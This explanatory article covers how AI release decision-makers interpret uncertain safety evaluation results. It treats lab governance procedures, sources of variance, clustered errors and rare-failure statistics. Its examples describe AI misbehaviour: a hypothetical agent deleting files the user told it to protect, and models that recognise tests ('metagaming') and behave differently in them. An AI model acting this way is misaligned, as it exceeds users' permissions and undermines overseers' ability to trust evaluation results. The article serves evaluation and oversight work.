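# How Decision-Makers Read Uncertain AI Evaluation Results When Approving a Release

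## Who decides on a release, and what evaluation evidence do they see?

A release decision is the choice of whether to make an AI model available to users, sometimes with conditions. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, test each one before deciding. They check, for example, whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it follows its instructions. The results usually vary. A model may refuse a dangerous request nineteen times and comply on the twentieth, and two graders may mark the same answer differently. Spread here means the variation in results across attempts, tasks, graders, test set-ups or expert estimates.

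Evaluation staff run the tests and summarise the results for the decision-maker, the person or committee with authority to approve, delay or refuse the release. The company then usually publishes a system card, which reports the test results and the safety reasoning. Outsiders cannot easily observe how decision-makers read these summaries, and nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on the people who approve frontier releases. The available evidence comes from public records of release decisions and from experiments on other readers, such as scientists, policymakers and forecasters. The main evidence on who decides is the companies' own published policies, which describe an intended procedure that may differ from the one followed.

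### Eight failures in a hundred runs

A run is one attempt by the model at one test task. Suppose evaluation staff want to know whether a coding agent deletes files that the user told it to leave alone. They make 100 runs, and in 8 of them the agent deletes a protected file. The failure rate, the share of runs in which the model does the thing the test exists to catch, is 8%. (In a test of weapons knowledge, a correct and useful answer therefore counts as a failure.)

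The 8% is the failure rate in these 100 runs, but the decision-maker cares about the underlying rate, and another 100 runs might easily give 5 failures or 11. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a rate p measured on n runs is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100), or about 2.7 percentage points. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Wilson's method, which works better for small counts than adding and subtracting two standard errors, gives a range from about 4% to about 15%.

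Inferential uncertainty is doubt about the true value of an average, and more data reduce it. With 800 failures in 10,000 runs, the rate is still 8%, but the interval narrows to roughly 7.5% to 8.5%. More data do not reduce outcome variability, which is how much individual results differ from one another. If a failure counts as 1 and a clean run as 0, the standard deviation of single runs is about 0.27 whether the staff make 100 runs or 10,000. After 10,000 runs they know the rate well but still cannot tell the next user whether the files will survive. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the narrow interval that the agent behaves consistently.

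This result puts the model's failure rate at 8%, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 15%. The hundred runs don't show whether that rate is acceptable, which depends on how much harm a deleted file would do, how many people will use the agent, what backups exist and what the company has said it will tolerate.

Suppose the company has set a risk threshold of 10%. A risk threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a company's policy or a law calls for safeguards or for withholding the model. The measured 8% is below the threshold, but the interval extends well above it, so the staff have not ruled out a true rate above 10%. To rule that out, they would have to show with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. A reader could take "below threshold" in a summary to mean three separate things at once: that the measured score is below the threshold, that the model's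 true rate is below it, and that the threshold is set at the right level.

### What drops out between the run and the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail how test results lead to a decision. Staff first run a suite of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a risk threshold. Staff compile the results, with any observations that should affect how people interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. They send the report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw out dangerous behaviour) or a laboratory study. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who make the final decision.

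The invented file-deleting agent shows what information a reader loses along such a route. A grader first reduces each transcript, which may record hours of work, to a 1 or a 0. That score doesn't record whether the agent deleted a scratch file or a customer database, whether it admitted this afterwards, or how close it came to deleting something in the 92 clean runs.

The average failure rate doesn't show which tasks the agent failed. If the 100 runs were 20 tasks tried five times each, the eight failures could be spread across eight tasks, or they could be all five attempts at one task and three at another. The rate is 8% either way. The interval of 4% to 15% also assumes that the runs are independent, so it is usually too narrow when failures cluster by task.

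Reporting a score only as above or below an indicative threshold omits how far the score is from the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, scores of 8% and 0.1% are both reported as "below".

The written report can restore some of this detail by describing the clustering or the near misses. OpenAI lists the methodological robustness of the tests among the factors that should inform the judgement. But staff will include a detail only if they think it is worth noting. Disagreement within the Safety Advisory Group can also be lost, because its Chair makes any final decision the group needs, and a divided group may still send up a single recommendation.

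The evaluation process often ends with a one-word rating for each risk. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capability. For AI self-improvement, only GPT-6.2 Astra reaches "High". The card also contains test results and discussion, but the ratings are what trigger obligations under the company's policy.

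Relying on summaries is reasonable because nobody can base a decision on thousands of transcripts. A decision-maker who suspects a problem can ask to see more, but a summary that shows no problems gives little reason to ask.

Evaluation figures do not capture all of the uncertainty about a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out those capabilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools and prompts. A confidence interval does not account for this, however many runs it is based on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. Readers of an evaluation report therefore have to judge whether a low score understates the danger or a high score overstates it.

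### Who recommends, who decides and who can object

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The officer is a staff member designated to carry out the policy. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and the company gathers internal feedback on the draft and usually some from trusted outsiders. Both decision-makers receive the report and the feedback.

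The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the Board, learn of the decision promptly afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026, the Trust may also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

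Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For a smaller step, the latest full report may predate the model. The procedure for drafting these reports has also loosened slightly. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "separate internal reviewers" were to comment on the draft. The July text refers only to soliciting internal feedback, which the company may use to improve the report. The feedback still goes to the decision-makers with the report, so the change may matter little in practice, but it weakens the guarantee that someone with some distance from the draft will read it.

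Staff can also object. Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all regular-clearance staff. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the policy, openly or anonymously. The Responsible Scaling Officer can receive these reports but also interprets the policy and approves deployments, so a complaint about the Officer must reach at least one member of the Board. These channels cover breaches of procedure, and an employee who thinks the Officer followed every step but misread the evidence has a less obvious way to object.

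OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership decides whether to proceed and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the Board may reverse. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, and may raise concerns about violations.

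The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside scorecard of AI companies, urges OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. This change would make the group's recommendation binding, but would not by itself make the group independent, because leadership appoints the members and the Chair and may renew the members' one-year terms.

It is unclear how far the 2025 arrangement still describes practice. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, and no successor appears to be public yet. The May 2026 governance framework still refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides, and gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight for European purposes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),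 a November post, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. According to the post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording is weaker than the 2025 text and leaves open whether every determination reaches the group.

It is also unclear who prepares the evidence. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks, and moved senior members into other teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Jain also publicly explained why the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI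 holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Google DeepMind and Amazon have described their arrangements more briefly. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind left approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", among them its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The company has since revised the framework, so the list may be out of date. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from the same month, requires the testing team to report any result above a critical capability threshold to senior leaders, including the head of the model development team and the chief security officer. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards before deployment. As worded, the framework does not require the team to report a result just below the threshold to senior leaders.

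### From preset levels to written arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, tied levels of model capability to AI Safety Level Standards, which are fixed sets of technical and operational measures. In it, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced preset lists of safeguards for future models with a call for "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. On sabotage, for example, a developer should argue that its systems will not act in ways that substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The policy still uses the old levels to label protections already in place.

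According to the changelog attached to version 3.0, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 and began asking for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. In 2026 it gave a similar reason for dropping the lists of safeguards, which it had found "overly rigid".

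Decisions seem to have required judgement even under the numerical rules. The first version of the policy called for a buffer expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic later disclosed that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. Staff had used observation and rough predictions instead. By February 2026, the thresholds themselves had also become hard to assess. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that reaching this conclusion with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

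Even a numerical threshold needs interpretation. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* set one at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Because readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, the company clarified in April that it meant the speed of progress in AI capabilities as a whole. In the current text's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). No set of runs measures this acceleration directly, so someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without the model.

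The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to return to quantitative thresholds tied to risk. With a numerical threshold, two people who see the same score must report the same result. But this works only where a test can measure the relevant quantity, and the sixfold buffer episode suggests that some of the old thresholds were based on quantities that tests could not measure. Written arguments avoid false precision, but readers can reach different conclusions from them. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback, observing that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

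The new format also makes the question of acceptability explicit. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks, so the people who judge how large a risk is also judge whether it is worth taking. OpenAI keeps its indicative thresholds but combines them with "holistic judgment". In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described structured, evidence-based safety arguments as a goal for the company's training runs. The deciding standards at the two companies are now "a strong argument" and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no figure for what counts as strong or sufficient.

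## Where does the spread in evaluation results come from?

The interval of 4% to 15% around the file-deleting agent's failure rate accounts only for chance differences between one set of 100 runs and another. The result could also have been different with other tasks, other instructions, another grader or last week's version of the model. An ordinary error bar, meaning a standard error or confidence interval computed from the runs of one test in one set-up, leaves out most of these sources of variation.

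| Source of variation | Do more runs of the same tasks reduce it? | Does an ordinary error bar include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of the model's output | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of tasks | No, but more tasks do | Only if the calculation groups runs by task |
| Prompts and tools | No | No |
| Effort spent drawing out the model's ability | No | No |
| Graders | Random slips, yes; consistent bias, no | Random slips only |
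| Differences between model versions | No | No |

### Random output

A language model picks each next token (a word or part of a word) at random from a weighted list, so one prompt can produce many answers. In a long task, a small early difference may lead an agent to open a different file and reach a very different result.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the score on a run as the sum of two parts: the model's long-run average on that task, and a random deviation from it. If staff run n tasks K times each, the variance of the overall score is

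[Var(x) + σ²/K] / n

and the standard error is its square root. Var(x) measures how much the long-run averages differ from task to task, and σ² is the average variance among runs of a single task. Extra runs increase K, which shrinks only the second term, while extra tasks increase n and shrink both. Miller illustrates this with tasks whose success rates range evenly from 0 to 1. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Even unlimited runs cannot cut it by more than two-thirds.

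Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens, to remove the randomness. At temperature zero, a model always gets right a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. This turns randomness within tasks into larger differences between tasks, which repetition cannot average out. In one of Miller's examples, the change triples the smallest variance that staff can reach by rerunning the test. In another, it also moves the average score from 67% to 75%.

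### Fifty tasks or five hundred runs?

Suppose a test of hacking ability has 50 tasks, and the model attempts each one 10 times. It solves 10 of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the other 40, so its average success rate is 20%.

If the staff treat the 500 runs as independent, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. But all ten runs of each task came out the same way, so the nine after the first added almost no information. The staff have in effect seen 50 results, which makes the standard error √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 points. The 95% interval widens from roughly 16–24% to roughly 9–31%. Running each task 100 times would shrink the first standard error to less than 0.6 points but leave the second at 5.7.

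Most real tests fall between full agreement within tasks and full independence. For these, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here N is the total number of runs, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs, i and j, of the same task. When runs of a task tend to score on the same side of the average, the products are positive and the error grows. In the hacking example, the ordinary variance is 3.2 (in squared percentage points) and the correction adds 28.8. The error is the square root of the total, 32, which is 5.7 points. If every task had the same 20% chance of success on each run, the correction would be close to zero and an error of 1.8 points would be about right.

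The file-deleting agent tried 20 tasks five times each, and the simple standard error was 2.7 points. If its eight failures were on eight different tasks, the clustered standard error is about 2.2 points. If it failed all five attempts at one task and three at another, the clustered standard error is about 5.7 points, though this is a rough estimate with so few tasks.

Miller computed the correction for Anthropic models on three public tests, and its size varied a great deal. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

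Whether the tasks should count as a sample depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. Someone interested only in these 50 hacking tasks could expect another round to give about 20% again, with an error near zero. Someone interested in hacking tasks in general needs the 5.7-point error, and the 1.8-point error is wrong for both purposes.

Even the 5.7 depends on the generous assumption that staff drew their tasks at random from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical and unseen. But staff usually write or choose tasks for a purpose. A customer-support test, in an example from Anthropic's engineering guidance, might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations. Its error bar would give no information about how the model handles a threat of legal action. If staff favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically, the average may be too high or too low, and clustering will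 not correct it.

### Two models on the same tasks

Anthropic's post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". If both models attempt the same tasks, staff can often measure the difference between their scores more precisely than either score.

Suppose an older model always solves six of the ten hacking tasks that the new one solves, and never solves any other. The scores are 12% and 20%. If the staff treat them as results from two unrelated tests, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 7 points. But the models perform identically on 46 of the 50 tasks, and an analysis of the task-by-task differences brings the error down to about 4. The general formula is

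√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so r is usually positive and the gain costs nothing.

Miller shows how this can change a conclusion by comparing two invented models. One leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but trails by 3.1 on coding and 2.7 on multilingual mathematics, so a simple count of wins favours the other model. With paired and clustered standard errors, only the 2.5-point lead can be distinguished from noise. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions and the coding test has 164.

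Staff can use the same reasoning to work out how many tasks they need. Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. This figure contains a slip, because the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes implies about 730. Both figures assume no run-to-run randomness. With one run per question and the same spread of difficulty as before, the requirement rises to more than 3,500. Many tests of dangerous abilities are far smaller than that, because experts must build each task by hand.

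Pairing only makes comparisons between models more precise. The new model's own 20% result remains just as uncertain, and if a risk threshold is set at 25%, the staff need to compare that result with the threshold.

### Prompts, tools and the setting of the test

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a news account of the November post, that results can shift with details as small as whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended and how the answer options are arranged. Running the multiple-choice version ten thousand times measures performance on that version very precisely, but doesn't show how much the format matters. To learn that, staff have to vary the format deliberately and compare the results.

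Testing an agent means choosing more settings, because an agent works inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and controls when it stops. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, as saying that each step from a model to a full system to several interacting agents brings in "a lot more sources of variance".

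Variation also comes from users. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) distinguish the randomness of a model's output from differences in how people phrase requests and act on the answers. They argue that standard tests treat these user differences as noise to eliminate, although they may determine whether a system works in practice. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own programme of large trials with human participants, but the distinction is useful. A test with one fixed prompt per task includes the randomness of the model's output but no variation among users.

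One remedy is to have another AI model play the user. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how Anthropic does this. The simulated user responds to the tested model's latest reply, so the conversation can develop differently each time. More runs will average over the simulated user's choices, but they cannot show whether real people would behave the same way. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate, so the failure rate also depends on the length of the conversation. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 10% of five-reply conversations fail, and about 33% of twenty-reply ones.

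The test environment may also differ from the one in which people will use the model. In its guidance on wellbeing tests, Anthropic tells researchers not to test through the programming interface if their claim is about a consumer chatbot. A model may also recognise that it is in a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself as well as the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which is surprising because one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often each would misbehave. Running the same test more times would not have removed the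 difference between test results and real use.

### Effort spent drawing out ability

OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out an ability as a lower bound, because staff may not have tried hard enough. Staff can try harder by giving the model better tools, more time or instructions from a specialist.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that companies put too little effort into this work and so underestimate their models. It adds that the results often look strong, and that companies seldom explain why those results are evidence of safety. The post is a critic's reading of reports from that time, and practice may have changed since. The error it describes consistently lowers scores, whereas sampling noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

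Evaluators also choose how much effort to allow when they set the number of attempts. The hacking model that always solves 10 tasks and never solves the other 40 will still solve 20% of them with ten tries at each. A model with a 20% chance on every task would solve about 89% of them at least once in ten tries. Both models average 20% per attempt, so a report that gives only this average would not show how much a user could gain by trying repeatedly.

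### Graders

Human graders disagree, and the usual practice of asking three to five people and taking the majority view discards that disagreement. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes work by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology on how to divide a limited number of ratings between items and raters. The researchers built a simulator based on five real sets of human ratings, covering toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures, and tested thousands of ways to divide the ratings. They generally needed more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion reliably, but about 1,000 ratings in total were often enough if divided well. When only the majority view mattered, many items with few raters each worked better.

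Staff increasingly use AI models to grade transcripts because there are too many for people to read. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these graders may miss harmful information or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. A grader might pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. These biases are consistent, so grading more runs makes the score more precise but not more accurate.

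Suppose an AI grader misses a quarter of the file-deleting agent's failures and wrongly flags 2% of its clean runs. If the true failure rate is 8%, the measured rate will be about 7.8%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 2.7%. Staff can correct for this if they know both error rates, which they can estimate by having experts grade a sample of the same runs. Under Anthropic's wellbeing guidance, researchers should calibrate graders against expert labels and report the agreement. A single agreement figure would not be enough for this correction, because it combines missed failures and false alarms.

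The definition of a failure can affect the result more than any of the sources above. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed data on a language model that ranked job applicants. They divided the selection rate of the least-selected group by that of the most-selected group. With the conventional cut-off of 0.8, 55.4% of cases counted as discriminatory (95% interval 54.1% to 56.7%). With another common cut-off, about 0.67, 20.7% did (19.7% to 21.8%). Each interval is less than 3 points wide, but changing the cut-off moved the result by almost 35 points.

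### Which version of the model?

Training the same model again from a different random starting point would produce a somewhat different model. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends replicating from different starting points to get an approximate lower bound on this uncertainty (*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations*, a 2025 post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum). This variation matters less for a release decision, because the company will release one particular trained model and can test that one.

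It matters whether the tested version is the one users will get. Staff may have tested an earlier snapshot, and later training may have changed the model's behaviour. Ryan notes that some tests also run with the standard safeguards switched off to measure the model's baseline behaviour. This is a sensible way to study what the model can do, but the resulting failure rate describes a system the company does not intend to release.

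Models that a provider hosts can change without the tester's knowledge. Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals*, a blog post from a company that sells evaluation services, reports that results from identical tests with AI graders moved by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. Scale suggests this happens because providers keep adjusting their models, and because many models send each query to a few of their specialised parts, a choice that can depend on which other users' queries arrive at the same moment. To reduce the variation, Scale combines three AI graders with slightly different instructions, which should smooth out random shifts but not a bias that all three share. An interval computed from one day's runs would not include shifts between days, so staff who want to measure them have to repeat the test on different days.

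### How often do reports show any variation?

Wilson and colleagues also examined 22 studies of fairness in AI hiring tools. Of the 28 sets of results in them, 21 were point estimates alone, with no interval, standard deviation or other measure of variation. Only four gave such a measure for every result. These are academic studies of hiring, so the proportion may be quite different for safety tests of frontier models. The Asimov's Addendum post makes the general judgement, without a count, that system cards for those models still mostly lacked intervals in March 2025.

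The post also quotes Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, as saying that the company measures error bars internally. Sanders attributes their absence from publications to "bad historical convention and laziness" and to the difficulty of writing for a worldwide audience. If OpenAI does measure them, its decision-makers may see error bars that the public does not. Sanders adds that error bars can themselves confuse readers, because a science test might have 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 answers to each question and 1 trained model, and any of these could be the "sample size".

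A published interval can also be wrong. Miller praises the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models for including confidence intervals, but argues that the intervals for reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow because they ignore that questions are grouped by passage. Miller recommends that every report give the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error beside each score. Readers could then see whether 500 runs came from 500 tasks or from 50.

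According to Ryan, Anthropic advised developers in November to prioritize three steps: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. It also advised them to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. This documentation may help a decision-maker more than a better error bar, because the prompts, tools, effort and model version affect the score but not the error bar, and a reader can allow for them only if the report describes them.

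## What does a given spread imply about risk and about the decision?

Suppose a report fully describes a flawless set-up. The staff drew 300 tasks at random from those that users will bring, graded the answers accurately and tested the version that the company will release. The model never failed. It could still fail many times after release, even though this looks like the easiest result to read.

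### No failures in 300 runs

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When a test of n runs produces no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3). For 300 runs, that limit is 1%. A model that fails once in every hundred uses would still pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time, so staff can rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses.

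| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 runs | Chance of at least one failure in 100 uses | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 63% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 10 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many clean runs, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. All these figures assume independent runs, so the limit would be higher if the 300 runs were really 30 tasks tried ten times each.

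How much a clean result should change someone's mind depends on which failure rates they are trying to tell apart. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test. A clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. At such low rates, the staff would learn more from one failure than from 520 clean runs. Kaur concludes that current public tests are big enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, though the true rates of the latter are contested and largely unmeasured.

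Comparing two models that both show zero failures is harder still. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a small model trained to write code that compares passwords without leaking information through its running time. A test of 2,000 runs typically finds no failures in either the original model or the retrained one, so it can't show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

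### A hundred tries at one prompt

If each use fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a failure rate of one in a million and a million uses a day, a company should expect one failure a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Very high scores can therefore hide large differences in the number of failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a system that works 99.9% of the time with one that works 99.999% of the time. Both would probably look perfect on a test of a few hundred tasks, but in a million uses the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about ten.

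The formula also assumes that every use carries the same risk. Two models that both fail on 1% of runs can behave differently, like the two hacking models that both averaged 20%. An erratic model has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt, while a consistent model always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. If someone picks a prompt at random and tries it 100 times, the chance of at least one failure is 63% with the erratic model and 1% with the consistent one. If they try 100 different prompts once each, the chance is 63% with both.

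The average rate is enough to predict the number of failures in ordinary traffic, but not what a persistent attacker can do. With the erratic model, an attacker can get any request through in about 100 tries on average. With the consistent model, most requests will never work, but once somebody finds a prompt that does, it will work every time for everyone they share it with. The company may be able to block those prompts if it can find them, which isn't an option with the erratic model.

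The two models also need different tests. If staff try 300 prompts once each, they have a 95% chance of seeing a failure from either model. If they try 30 prompts ten times each, the chance is still 95% for the erratic model but only 26% for the consistent one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines three measures, two of which separate these cases. Each uses a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Worst-query risk is the highest such probability among n prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once. The erratic and consistent models have the same aggregate risk, but the erratic model has a worst-query risk of 1% and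 a behaviour frequency of zero, while the consistent model has a behaviour frequency of 1% and, in any large sample, a worst-query risk of 100%.

Real models show some of both patterns. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next token. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. Wording also mattered a great deal. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

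Readers can't always tell from published results which pattern a model has. Kaur points to the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, an early system card. Staff sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. Decision-makers need that rate because users receive individual responses.

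### From a failure rate to a decision

Whether a rate is low enough depends on what a failure costs and what a success is worth. Let b be the benefit of a use that goes well and L the loss from a failure, both measured against not releasing the model. The expected value of one use is

(1 − p)b − pL

and this is positive when

p < b/(b + L)

If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a good use does good, the limit is 1%.

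This expression is linear in p, so decision-makers can replace an uncertain rate with its expected value. A rate known to be 0.9% and a rate equally likely to be 0% or 1.8% lead to the same decision. The width of the interval matters only if it changes the expected rate, which surprises people who think a wide interval is in itself a reason for caution.

The expected rate depends on what the staff believed before the test, which statisticians call the prior. A prior can be expressed as a set of imaginary earlier runs. If the prior is worth f failures in r runs, then after n clean runs the expected rate is f/(r + n). A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, is worth one failure in two runs. With that prior, 50 clean runs give an expected rate of 1/52, or 1.9%, and the company should withhold the model. After 300 clean runs the expected rate is 1/302, or 0.33%,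 and the company should release it.

The uniform prior has an expected failure rate of 50%, which is strange for a model trained to be safe. The table shows how the decision changes with other priors under the same 1% limit.

| Prior | After 0 failures in 50 runs | After 0 failures in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1 failure in 2 runs) | 1.9%, withhold | 0.33%, release |
| Jeffreys (half a failure in 1 run) | 0.98%, release | 0.17%, release |
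| Similar model failed in 1 of 1,000 runs | 0.10%, release | 0.08%, release |
| Similar model failed in 3 of 100 runs | 2.0%, withhold | 0.75%, release |
| Similar model failed in 10 of 200 runs | 4.0%, withhold | 2.0%, withhold |

The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice for people who claim to know little in advance, and at 50 runs it leads to the opposite decision from the uniform prior. When the choice between them changes the decision, the test is too small to settle the question. The last three rows include the earlier model's runs as if they were runs of the new one, which is reasonable only if the two models are alike.

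There is some evidence that the previous model's rate of misbehaviour is a good starting point for forecasting a new model's. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT. The new model writes the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. For GPT-5.4, the paper compares these forecasts with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it did better on 8. The old rate is therefore a weaker guide when something has changed, which is also when a release decision is hardest.

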